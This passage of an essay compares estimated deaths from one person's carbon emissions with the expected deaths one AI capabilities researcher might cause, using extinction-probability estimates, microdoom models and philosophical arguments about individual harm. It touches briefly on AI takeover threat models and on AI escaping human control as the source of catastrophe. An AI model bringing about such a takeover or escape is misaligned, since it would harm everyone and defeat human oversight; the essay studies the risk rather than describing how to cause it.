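Those are tonnes of carbon, and each one forms 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it combines with oxygen. The rule therefore means one death per 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.35 deaths from an American's lifetime emissions. Mistaking the tonnes of carbon for tonnes of carbon dioxide would give 1.3 deaths.

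The figure of 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide per death is close to Bressler's 4,434, but this is little evidence that either is right. Bressler projects 83 million deaths by 2100 from 4.1°C of warming, while Pearce and Parncutt assume twelve times as many from 2°C, over a longer period and from every cause. The figures per tonne are close because Bressler estimates the deaths added by one more tonne at temperatures where deaths rise steeply, while the 1,000-tonne rule averages deaths over all emissions.

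The weak point is the figure of a billion deaths, which is a tenth of a future population of ten billion, or ten million deaths a year for a century. Pearce and Parncutt put the present toll at roughly one million a year. They defend the larger number by listing the ways heat, drought and rising seas threaten food and water. This shows that many people will be in danger, but not that a tenth of the population will die. Katz-Rosene notes that American death rates fell during the Great Depression despite widespread hunger and unemployment, so hardship does not cause deaths at a fixed rate. Pearce and Parncutt call the rule an order-of-magnitude estimate, which would allow anything from about 0.04 to 3.5 deaths from one American's lifetime emissions.

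| Estimate | Deaths included | Count ends | CO₂ per death | Deaths per average American lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model, 4.1°C of warming | Heat and cold | 2100 | 4,434 tonnes | 0.29 |
| 2021 model, 2.4°C of warming | Heat and cold | 2100 | 9,318 tonnes | 0.14 |
| 2025 model, rising incomes protect people | Heat and cold | 2300 | 7,309 tonnes | 0.17 |
| 2025 model, no added protection | Heat and cold | 2300 | 2,542 tonnes | 0.50 |
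| 1,000-tonne rule | All causes | No fixed date | about 3,670 tonnes | 0.35 |

### Companies and gas fields

Researchers have recently applied the marginal method to particular emitters. *For the first time, we linked a new fossil fuel project* (Perkins-Kirkpatrick, King and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emissions from the Scarborough gas project off Western Australia will cause 484 additional heat-related deaths this century in Europe alone. Perkins-Kirkpatrick told ANU that emissions from most new Australian fossil fuel projects are described as "negligible" on a global scale (*New WA fossil fuel site will have major impact on people*).

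*New modelling predicts heat deaths from fossil fuel projects*, in HVAC&R News, puts the project's lifetime emissions at 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At Bressler's 2025 rate, those emissions would kill about 120,000 people worldwide by 2300. Europe's 2% share is about 2,400 deaths, perhaps half of them within a century. The Australian figure is lower, even though it leaves out the cold deaths that warming prevents. The two estimates are still within a factor of about three, which is decent agreement for this subject. A European count also captures only a small part of the worldwide harm.

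Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, estimated how many lives 3,084 companies would save by keeping their promises to cut emissions. For each company, they used a climate model and mortality functions based partly on Bressler's work to compare keeping the promise with emitting at the 2023 rate until 2049. Over 92% of the companies would each save at least one life by 2100, and all 3,084 together would save 4.4 million.

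Companies that emit between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year would lower the global temperature by about a hundred-millionth of a degree, which is too little for any instrument to detect. The figure for lives saved comes from the model, which assumes that the relationship between temperature and death holds for changes this small and will stay the same until 2100. Baldassare and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship will probably change, because more people will have air conditioning.

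*Oil industry's emissions may lead to extensive heat fatalities*, in Environmental Health News, describes a widely reported estimate by the campaign group Global Witness. It links the projected emissions of Shell, BP, TotalEnergies, ExxonMobil and Chevron up to 2050 to 11.5 million heat deaths by 2100. Those emissions come to 51 billion tonnes, so the estimate works out at about 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne, which matches Bressler's 2021 rate for a world heading towards 4.1°C. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence for that rate, and any error in the rate also affects the 11.5 million. The estimate also applies a rate for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 to emissions as late as 2050, which have thirty fewer years to cause deaths before the count stops.

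## What does the same arithmetic give for one AI researcher?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the expected deaths that one capabilities researcher causes. The closest work is a handful of rough models that estimate how much one more AI safety researcher lowers the risk. The figures below for a capabilities researcher therefore only illustrate what certain assumptions imply. Climate modellers can fit their curves to millions of recorded deaths from heat and cold, but no AI catastrophe has happened that could provide similar data.

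There are three ways to do the sum. One is the share method. The other two are versions of the marginal method, because one more researcher might make a catastrophe more likely or make it happen sooner, when people are less prepared.

### Where the probability comes from

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. He had spent three years as a capabilities researcher there and at its rival OpenAI, working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million views.

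Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He was talking about future systems, and he considers the current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

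Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that prominent people in AI had been giving numbers similar to Hubinger's for years, though many people took the post for a blunder, or for fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey dates from 2022, so marketing for a share sale in 2026 cannot explain the answers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI.

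Even so, 10% is not a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the complaint that such numbers are only gut feelings. Inside an AI company, "10%" can also mean "I have no idea, but I can't rule it out," and no one can safely multiply a number used that way by eight billion.

Because the estimates are so far apart, it is useful to do the sum with a lower figure as well, such as 1%. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to avoid speculation by comparing advanced AI with things that resemble it in some respect, such as corporations and human intelligence. Depending on the comparison, he got a chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His averages ran from about 0.03% to 4%, a range that includes 1%.

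An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of the people now alive would die in expectation. If a reader's 10% refers to a takeover, the figures that follow would be roughly half as large.

### Dividing the risk among the contributors

The share method needs three numbers:

expected deaths per contributor = *p* × *N* ÷ *n*

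Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, *N* is the number of people now alive and *n* is the number of people who contribute to the risk. The sum includes all of *p* because the risk would not exist if nobody built advanced AI.

With a 10% chance, 8.2 billion people and 100,000 contributors, the total is 820 million expected deaths, or 8,200 for each contributor. With a 1% chance and a million contributors, the total is 82 million, or 82 for each contributor.

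Even 82 deaths is nearly 500 times the 0.17 that Bressler's newer model gives for an average American's lifetime emissions. The totals are much closer. Cullity's climate total was 540 million deaths over a thousand years, about two-thirds of the 820 million for AI, but he divided it by two billion. Dividing the AI total by two billion gives 0.41 of a death, which is comparable to the climate estimates. The AI researcher's number is so large mainly because far fewer people build AI than burn fuel.

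It therefore matters a great deal who counts as a contributor.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. It counts people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools. This definition is stricter than most earlier ones, but it would still include an engineer who trains a model to spot cracked biscuits on a conveyor belt, who probably adds nothing to the danger from superintelligence.

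Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people who have produced something visible, such as a research paper or a new model. It lists 220,520 in the United States in 2025, and its figures for 21 countries, not including China, add up to about 523,000. The broadest count, in interface's *Talent in talent out*, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide but also leaves out China's domestic workforce. A million contributors is therefore a low figure if the sum includes everyone with a technical job in AI.

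A much narrower count would include only the companies that build the most powerful systems. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500 as of July 2026. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company planned to grow to about 8,000, hiring salespeople as well as researchers. Only a few companies build such systems, so 20,000 is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, for their combined technical staff.

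| Who counts as a contributor | Number | Deaths each at 10% | Deaths each at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of the leading companies (a guess) | 20,000 | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| A round figure for a wider group | 100,000 | 8,200 | 820 |
| AI development workers, United States only | 519,000 | 1,580 | 158 |
| AI authors and inventors, 21 countries without China | 523,000 | 1,570 | 157 |
| A round figure for a broad count | 1,000,000 | 820 | 82 |
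| Technical AI professionals, without China's workforce | 1,600,000 | 510 | 51 |

The broad counts probably suit the question less well, even though they come from data, because Hubinger's 10% is about superintelligence and most of the 1.6 million are working on something else. The narrow count leaves out people who would have some claim to a share of the responsibility, since the leading companies rely on published research, programming tools and chip designs from people they don't employ. For a researcher at one of these companies, something near the 100,000 row seems fair, though that rests on a judgement about what causes the danger rather than on labour market data.

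A headcount also leaves out how long people work. Nolt compared one person's lifetime emissions with everyone's emissions over a long period, so the equivalent for a researcher is her years of work divided by everyone's years of work on the dangerous system. If 100,000 people work on it for twenty years, they put in two million years of work. A researcher who stays for ten of those years does 1/200,000 of the work, so her share at 10% is 4,100 deaths instead of 8,200.

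Research also takes money for chips and electricity, and a researcher without them could do very little. If half the credit belongs to the people who supply the money and the machines, her figure falls from 4,100 to 2,050. The share method has no rule for dividing credit between an engineer and an investor. This problem hardly arises for carbon dioxide, because a tonne has the same effect whoever emits it.

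### What one more worker adds

People considering a career in AI safety would like to know the marginal figure, which is how much safer the world would be if they joined. Models that try to estimate this use microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, one microdoom is 8,200 expected deaths. That is also each contributor's share when a 10% risk is divided equally among 100,000 people.

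The simplest of these models starts with 350 people working on AI safety. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, for example from 40% to 20%. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling lowers the risk by about another 1.2 points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms, or about 400,000 expected deaths.

The 49 is easy to check. If one worker achieves nothing and 100,000 achieve the full 20 points, the reduction from *n* workers is

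*R*(*n*) = 0.20 × ln *n* ÷ ln 100,000

and the next worker adds roughly the slope of that curve:

0.20 ÷ (*n* × ln 100,000) = 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.51) ≈ 0.0000496

That is between 49 and 50 microdooms. The ideal size has little effect because only its logarithm enters the calculation. Raising it from 100,000 to ten million lowers the result only to 35. The 20 points, which are a guess, matter much more, because halving them halves the result.

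On the same curve, the first 350 workers have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. Because of diminishing returns, that average is almost six times what the next person adds.

Another version of the model accounts for unequal influence. It assumes that the existing 350 people reduce the risk by 10 points in total and that a tenth of them have nine-tenths of the impact, a lopsided pattern known as a Pareto distribution. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, and one who ranks above 90% of her colleagues averts 269. The mean is 286, higher than either, because a few people at the top raise it. That mean is 10 points divided by 350, so this version is the share method with an added guess about who gets the larger shares. A third version assumes that each added person reduces the risk by the same amount. If growing from 350 people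 to 10,000 would remove 10 points of risk, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms.

The figure of 350 is now out of date. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI. With 3,000 workers, the logarithmic curve implies that each newcomer averts 5.8 microdooms, or about 48,000 expected deaths.

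To run the model in reverse for a capabilities researcher, we cannot just put a minus sign in front of the 49. She joins a different and much larger field, so we need a new curve, linking the number of people who make AI more powerful to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that the risk would be zero with one such worker and is 10% with 100,000, and that it rises with the logarithm of their number. One more worker then adds

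0.10 ÷ (100,000 × 11.51) ≈ 0.000000087

or 0.087 microdooms, which is about 710 expected deaths. In the more cautious case, with a 1% risk and a million workers, the result is about 6. The corresponding shares were 8,200 and 82, so the logarithmic curve makes her contribution between a twelfth and a fourteenth of the average.

This calculation assumes that safety work stays fixed while capabilities work grows, although a more powerful model may also give safety researchers something better to study. It also assumes that the company would otherwise have left her post empty, which is doubtful when so many people want such jobs. There is also much less reason to use a logarithm here. Safety researchers presumably start with the most useful projects, so later recruits have less useful work left. Capabilities researchers may run short of easy projects too, but that would slow the growth in what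 AI can do, and danger need not grow in proportion to ability. The last small improvement before a system can escape human control might add more risk than all the earlier ones.

If the two curves are taken at face value, one more safety researcher in a field of 3,000 prevents about 67 times as many deaths as one more capabilities researcher causes in a field of 100,000. A factor of 33 comes from the difference in field size, and a factor of two comes from assuming 20 points for safety and 10 for capabilities. Nobody has evidence for either curve, so it would be unwise to conclude that one safety career makes up for 67 capabilities careers.

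### Bringing the date forward

Extra capabilities researchers may mainly cause AI systems to be built sooner, with little effect on what people eventually build. If so, the harm they do is to leave others less time to prepare.

Suppose that one more year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point. One per cent of 8.2 billion people is 82 million, so the extra year would prevent 82 million expected deaths. A year has 8,760 hours, so bringing the catastrophe one hour nearer would add about 9,400 expected deaths.

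One researcher's career might bring the dangerous system forward by roughly an hour. If 100,000 people would need ten years to build it, and one more person of average ability joins them for the whole period, the work takes about one part in 100,000 less time. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the extra researcher brings the date forward by about 53 minutes, which causes 8,200 expected deaths.

This matches the earlier figure of 8,200 deaths by coincidence, because one percentage point a year for ten years adds up to 10%, the whole risk in the first calculation. If a year of preparation reduced the risk by only a fifth of a percentage point, the 53 minutes would correspond to 1,640 deaths.

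The premise about the extra year is the weakest part of the sum, and people dispute it for different reasons. Little research exists to settle the matter. According to *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, people have put a lot of effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive and apparently much less into working out how its arrival date affects the risk.

One reason for doubt is that safety research may need powerful AI. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more capable models will help work out how to make their successors safe. If so, an extra year with weaker models might achieve little. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made this argument but still favours slowing down, because he thinks racing towards AI systems that build better versions of themselves is risky. Another reason is that a delay at one company may let a less careful one take the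 lead. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff use this theory to justify staying in the race.

A one-point reduction from a year's work also has to be plausible given the total risk. It is a tenth of the risk for someone who puts the total at 10%, but all of it for someone who puts the total at 1%. If the second person instead expects a year's work to remove a tenth of the risk, her figure is 0.1 percentage points, and losing an hour corresponds to 940 deaths.

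In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a harder problem for anyone who counts only people now alive. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 7,100 an hour, and argues that a superintelligence that turned out well could prevent most of these deaths. If there is a 90% chance that things turn out well, and if AI would then stop all the deaths at once, making it arrive an hour sooner saves about 6,400 people. The net toll of arriving an hour sooner then falls from 9,400 deaths to about 3,000.

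If the risk is 1%, the result reverses. Speeding up AI by an hour causes 940 deaths and prevents about 7,000, so on these assumptions the capabilities researcher is saving lives. If the risk is 10%, waiting breaks even when each year of delay reduces the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

The result depends heavily on how much AI extends people's lives. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to around 1,400 years. Because the average person has only 40 years left, launching superintelligence immediately would then be better than never launching it, even with a 97% chance of killing everyone. If people gained only 20 years, the highest chance at which launching would still be better is 33%. Anyone who doubts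 that AI will abolish ageing within a few years of its arrival would subtract far fewer than 6,400 lives from the deaths attributed to an hour.

Bostrom compares different launch dates as well as launching with never launching, and his argument doesn't imply that sooner is always better. In his model, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the starting risk is low. When the risk is higher, it is better to wait for safety work to reduce it, though usually for less than ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk only a little, or very fast, because most of the benefit comes early. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

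The effect also depends on when in the process she saves the hour. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. A researcher who speeds up the early work might therefore do no harm if the companies spend the time she saves on testing at the end. If they release the system as soon as it works, they don't use that hour for testing.

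## Is a contribution this small a harm to anyone?

The sums for the driver and the researcher both multiply a tiny fraction by an enormous loss. Some philosophers think one person's part is too small to hurt anybody, a view Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, calls individual denialism. Its defenders accept that humanity's emissions together kill people, but deny that any one person's emissions do. If they are right, the marginal method gives zero for the driver however large the total is, and a capabilities researcher might hope for the same result.

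### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for pleasure, so that nobody could defend the trip as necessary. He concluded that no defensible moral principle forbids the drive. Even the obvious candidate, that people should not cause harm, does not forbid it, he argued, because warming hurts people only through storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, and nobody can trace any of those to his drive. His exhaust might warm the globe by an infinitesimal amount, though he doubted even that.

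In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, Vance compares burning a gallon of petrol to adding a single drop from an eye-dropper to a flood that is washing away homes and drowning people. The flood is one metre deep and covers an area more than forty times the size of Vatican City. Burning the petrol adds carbon dioxide to the air in the same proportion as the drop adds water to the flood. Vance thinks it most plausible that the drop does no additional harm.

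He is right about the proportion. The flood contains roughly 350 trillion drops, and the carbon dioxide from a gallon is about one part in 350 trillion of what is already in the atmosphere. But the flood is a poor guide to the size of the harm, partly because a flood that size cannot do much more than drown a town. If it drowns 1,000 people, the drop's proportional share is about six thousandths of a second of one life. The same fraction of Nolt's two billion victims, counting each as a whole life lost, is more than three hours of one life. Nolt's total may well be too high, but a tenth of it would still give twenty minutes.

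Hiller replies in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* that the denialists leave the total harm without a cause. The gas from one drive is the same kind of gas that everyone else emits. If it does no harm, then nobody's emissions do, yet the denialists agree that people are dying from those emissions. The same reasoning would make a power station harmless. A typical American coal-fired station emits as much as a 25-mile Sunday drive about every ninth of a second, so if the drive is harmless because it is small, so is each ninth of a second of the station's emissions.

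### Slimy oil and thinning hair

Denialists reply to Hiller that the emissions cause the harm together. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, compare dangerous climate change to the sliminess of a puddle of oil, in which no single molecule is even slightly slimy. Philosophers call a property emergent when the whole has it and the parts do not. If climate harm is emergent, only a very large group of greenhouse gas molecules produces any of it, and a single drive doesn't produce even a small part. They also compare the drive to plucking one hair, which makes no difference to whether a man is bald.

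In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell agrees that a molecule on its own does nothing, but denies that this tells us anything about adding a molecule to a large collection. He gives the example of ice, whose crystal structure takes at least 275 water molecules to form. Being ice is an emergent property, but adding one molecule to a cluster of 274 can still give the cluster that property.

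Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong find it implausible that one extra molecule of engine oil lowers the chance of a breakdown by one part in 10²⁵. Chappell replies that the first molecule may well do less than that, but then some later molecule must do more, because a full measure of oil protects the engine.

The comparison with baldness fails for a different reason. No particular hair makes a man bald, because nobody has settled how few hairs count as bald, but whether someone has died of heat doesn't depend on how people define a word. Vance builds a more troubling case on one of Parfit's, in which 1,000 torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but after 1,000 turns she is in severe pain. Following the philosopher Julia Nefsky, Vance concludes that there is no notch at which the harm begins. That may be right about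 pain, but if someone could remove the world's emissions one drive at a time, the death toll would end up millions lower, so it would have to fall somewhere along the way.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks how denialists could know that individuals cause no climate harm. Nobody can be sure whether one drive causes harm, because that would require comparing the actual future with the future in which the car stayed in the garage. An estimator doesn't need to know this, because she wants only an average over the possibilities, but a denialist needs the harm to be zero every time.

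Vance thinks the drive is wrong even if it makes no difference. In another of his examples, four people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone trapped inside, although three would be enough. They say they only want light exercise, and a passing jogger joins in for the same reason. The jogger changes nothing and wishes nobody dead, but he plainly shouldn't push. If Vance is right, a strong feeling that the driver or the researcher does something wrong is not evidence that the expected number of deaths they cause is above zero, since people have the same feeling about the jogger.

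An AI catastrophe would be emergent too, because the danger belongs to a whole system in a particular setting, and no single research paper or piece of code can kill everyone. But everyone's death is a definite outcome, not a vague one. If a project with 100,000 contributors ends in catastrophe and would not with none, then removing them one at a time must at some point change the outcome, or at least its probability.

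*Don't Join the Joyride* (Skjerve and Lavik, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of emergence, and the distinction matters more for AI than for the climate. In the first, the harm depends only on the number of contributions. Parents who refuse a measles vaccine for their child put nobody else in danger while almost all other children have had it, but if enough parents refuse, the disease spreads. In the second, the harm depends on how different actions combine. One person lights a petrol stove in a tent where someone is asleep, another seals the vents, and the sleeper dies of carbon monoxide poisoning.

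Skjerve and Lavik group climate change with the measles case, because what matters is the quantity of gas. AI research may be closer to the tent case, in which two people's actions together kill a sleeper and either person could have prevented the death by doing nothing. For example, one team's training method might be dangerous only in combination with another team's decision to skip a test. When contributions combine like this, one contributor's effect can be as large as the whole harm, rather than a share of it. Contributors whose work was not part of the dangerous combination have no effect.

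### The diluted poison

Kawall uses a story in which an evil genius offers a choice between giving a whole dose of poison to one person and dividing it among two billion. The whole dose would kill someone and the divided dose would probably hurt nobody, but Nolt's arithmetic would seem to treat the two options as equal. Kawall thinks an American's emissions are more like the divided dose, because they spread through the whole atmosphere and don't go straight into anyone's lungs.

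He admits in a footnote that the analogy is imperfect, partly because billions of other people are also emitting. Those people matter because a trace of poison is harmless only to someone who has taken little or nothing else. If two billion poisoners each divide a lethal dose among the same two billion victims, every victim swallows a full dose. If one poisoner stays home, each victim gets very slightly less. People differ in how much poison they can survive, so with that many victims, somebody may be close enough to the limit that the reduction saves their life.

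The image is also misleading about the form of the harm, because it suggests that warming leaves two billion people each one two-billionth dead. Warming kills some people outright and leaves others unharmed, and a little more gas slightly raises the number it kills.

The poison analogy fits the AI case even less well. A researcher who adds one microdoom gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of a lethal dose, rather than a trace of poison. For any one person this is a small risk, about the chance of a fatal crash in 90 miles of American driving. If these risks were independent of one another, she would almost certainly kill close to 8,200 people.

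With AI, everyone faces the same outcome, so the researcher's work kills either everyone or no one, even though the average number of deaths is the same. She can argue that her work will probably make no difference, which is a claim about small probabilities, but not that the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to feel.

### Smooth, stepped or chaotic

What one person's emissions can do depends on how emissions turn into harm, and Cullity considers three pictures of the relationship.

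Cullity rejects the smooth picture, on which every extra molecule makes the world very slightly warmer and people very slightly worse off, by amounts too small to notice. Individual denialism is most tempting on that picture, because it is easy to think that an imperceptible harm is no harm. But a person either dies or doesn't, and a warmer world has additional storms and epidemics as well as stronger versions of the old ones. Even the gradual harms are not perfectly smooth. When wells dry up, people have to walk further for water, but one person's yearly emissions don't lengthen everyone's walk by a two-billionth.

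If harm rises in steps as emissions increase, most emissions change nothing, while a few set off an extra storm or epidemic. The denialist is then right that most drives do no harm, but some do, and no driver can tell whether hers is one of them. Cullity compares her to someone who dumps toxic waste near a town, knowing that it probably won't reach the water supply. The dumper has done expected harm even though probably nobody gets hurt.

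A common objection is that no driver could keep warming from crossing a threshold that brings more deaths, because someone else's exhaust would push it across a moment later. Vance quotes the philosopher Mark Budolfson making this objection. Cullity replies by comparing a world whose temperature peaks 2°C above the pre-industrial level with one that peaks at 5°C, where more people die. If the peak rose from 2°C to 5°C by a billionth of a degree at a time, it would take three billion increments, and the extra deaths would have to occur at some of them. An American's lifetime emissions add a little over half a billionth of a degree, so they could cause some of those deaths. The objection would work if emitting less only delayed the same peak, but with a lower peak, some thresholds are never crossed.

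Broome relies on Cullity's third picture, the chaotic one. He argues that the atmosphere is so unstable that a Sunday drive will completely change the weather a few decades later. Typhoons will form in different places and cholera will break out among different people, so the drive will cause some deaths and prevent others. Broome thinks there is no chance that the drive does neither harm nor good. He thinks harm is slightly more likely than good, because more carbon dioxide means more dangerous weather overall. Some experts doubt that such small disturbances usually grow to the size of a storm, though they may occasionally.

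For the estimates, Cullity does not need to know which of the last two pictures is right. A drive might very rarely set off a disaster, or it might constantly reshuffle disasters with a slight bias towards more of them. In both cases, the expected harm is the drive's average effect.

An AI catastrophe resembles the stepped picture with only one step, from nobody dead to everyone dead. Nobody knows how much work it would take to reach that step, or whether the field ever will, so the probability of reaching it can rise gradually as people do more work, even though the deaths would come all at once.

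The effects of one person's AI research are also partly chaotic. A chance discovery might lead other researchers towards systems that people can inspect and control, or towards systems that they cannot, and the discoverer may have no idea which. With the climate, this kind of luck mostly averages out over billions of drives and thousands of storms, and records of weather and disease show that the bad effects outnumber the good. There is no similar evidence of whether one AI researcher's accidental effects tend to be good or bad. Expected harm makes sense on both pictures of AI, but the claim that it is greater than zero depends on arguments about where the field is heading.

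### Breathing and staying at home

Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, thinks Broome's argument proves too much. People breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, and each breath disturbs the atmosphere, as exhaust does. By Broome's reasoning, then, someone who could comfortably skip one breath every two days ought to do so, and ought to give up playing the clarinet too. Bakshi takes it as obvious that people may breathe normally, and says we should dismiss any argument that implies otherwise.

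Climate scientists usually explain that the carbon in a person's breath comes from plants, which recently took it out of the air. Bakshi says Broome cannot use this explanation, because only expected harm matters to him. But the explanation is about expected harm, because most of the carbon in a loaf of bread returns to the air even if nobody eats it and it rots, while petrol that nobody burns stays underground.

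The figures would be tiny even without this reply. A person takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day, so if the carbon in breath were fossil carbon, one breath would cause about one 150-billionth of a death at Bressler's newer rate, or about 0.015 seconds of somebody's life. A reader can accept this figure and still think it permissible to breathe. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly worry that a ban on every non-zero harm would rule out cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reply that people have to weigh a small harm against what they get for it. Pinching a stranger's finger for no reason is wrong, though the pain lasts only a second, but a hot dinner justifies a little harm. The breathing example therefore counts against a rule that forbids any expected harm, but it does not affect the estimates.

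Bakshi also argues that, by Broome's reasoning, staying at home is wrong too. A person who doesn't drive still moves around and breathes, which also changes the weather, so she seems to do expected harm as well. But expected harm is measured against an alternative, and driving and staying at home cannot each be worse than the other. Both change which storms occur, and on average those changes make neither option better, but only driving adds fossil carbon.

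Bakshi has a stronger case about offsetting, which means paying to remove as much carbon dioxide as one emits. Broome recommends it, and says that people who successfully offset all their emissions do no harm by them. This is hard to reconcile with his view of the weather. If a drive moves a typhoon, planting trees afterwards will not move it back, and someone may drown who would have lived if the driver had neither driven nor planted. Broome can still say that the driver does no *expected* harm, provided the trees do take up the gas, and quickly. Bakshi denies even this, on the grounds that the trees would have to remove the same molecules immediately. The delay does affect the warming, but which molecules the trees remove does not.

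A more serious objection is about how the harm is measured. Broome takes his figure for expected harm from the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage from one more tonne of emissions. Bakshi points out that PAGE, a model economists use to make this estimate, adds a billion tonnes to the world's emissions and divides the resulting damage by a billion. A denialist can accept the model's figure for a billion tonnes without accepting that one tonne does a billionth of that damage.

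Any figure for deaths per tonne that comes from dividing up the effect of a large pulse of emissions is an average. Nobody has ever observed the harm from a single tonne. But if a billion tonnes enter the atmosphere one after another, their separate effects must add up to the total, so someone who doesn't know where her own tonne comes in the sequence should expect it to have the average effect.

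### One chance in a million

If a 10% total risk is divided equally among 100,000 contributors, the researcher's share is one in a million. She might say that a sensible person ignores a chance that small.

There are serious arguments for ignoring some small probabilities. Bakshi mentions the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the practice with cases like the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of game adds £1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even £100 to play. A player who ignores every chance below one in a million counts only the first nineteen tosses and values the game at £19, which seems much more reasonable. Other philosophers reject this approach and accept that a big enough prize can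 outweigh any odds against winning it.

One in a million is a high cut-off, though. Hiller thinks a 1-in-100,000 risk of ruining a life is too large to neglect, and at Bressler's newer rate the same Sunday drive has about a 1-in-500,000 chance of causing a death. A cut-off just above one in a million would count that drive but not the researcher's contribution. Yet her chance of causing harm is only ten times smaller than Hiller's 1 in 100,000, and the loss is 8.2 billion times larger, so her expected harm is 820 million times that of his driver. Such a cut-off would also excuse a lot of careless driving. If carelessness doubles the risk of a fatal crash, a careless driver could go nearly 90 miles before the added risk reached one in a million.

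If all 100,000 contributors apply the rule correctly, each counts their own contribution as zero, so the total is zero, even though together they are running a 10% risk of killing everyone. A chief executive who employs 4,000 of them could not ignore the risk in the same way, because 4,000 chances in a million is 0.4%.

The result also depends on how finely people divide their decisions. A ten-year career contains about 2,500 working days. If the whole career adds one chance in a million, each day adds one in 2.5 billion, so a researcher who decides each morning whether to go to work can ignore the risk even with a much lower cut-off. Similarly, a driver could dismiss one Sunday drive at 1 in 100,000, but one drive a week for fifty years makes 2,600 drives, which add up to 2.6% of a ruined life.

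To avoid these results, people would have to apply the cut-off to the risk that everyone creates together. If that total is 10%, or even 1%, the researcher can't use the rule to dismiss her share. Someone who puts the total at one in a billion might still have a reason to ignore it, but that reason would apply to the whole industry, regardless of the size of the researcher's part in it.

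## Is one more person's effect the same as the average share?

The driver's quarter of a death and the researcher's one-in-a-million chance are both averages. The researcher's figure is a 10% risk divided among 100,000 people. The effect of her choice is the difference in risk between having 100,000 contributors and having 99,999, which could be much more than one in a million, much less, or zero.

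### A hundred contributors

Suppose 100 people contribute equally to a project, and a catastrophe follows if the number of contributors reaches some unknown threshold. The average share is the chance of catastrophe divided by 100. One person's marginal effect is the chance that the threshold is exactly 100, because only then would that person's withdrawal prevent the catastrophe.

If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, there is a 10% chance that 100 contributors are enough to reach it, so the average share is 0.1%. The 100th contributor makes the difference only if the threshold is exactly 100, which also has a 0.1% chance, so division gives the right answer in this case.

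If the threshold is certain to be below 50, the catastrophe is certain with 100 people, and the average share is 1%. But it would be just as certain with 99, so the effect of one more person is zero.

If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 91 to 110, ten of the twenty possibilities are at or below 100, so the chance of catastrophe is 50% and the average share is 0.5%. The chance that the threshold is exactly 100 is 5%, so one person's effect is ten times the average share.

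The marginal figure divided by the average is roughly the percentage by which expected harm grows when contributions grow by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. If 1% more contributions bring 1% more harm, the two figures are equal. If they bring 2% more harm, the marginal figure is twice the average, and if they bring 0.5% more, it is half the average.

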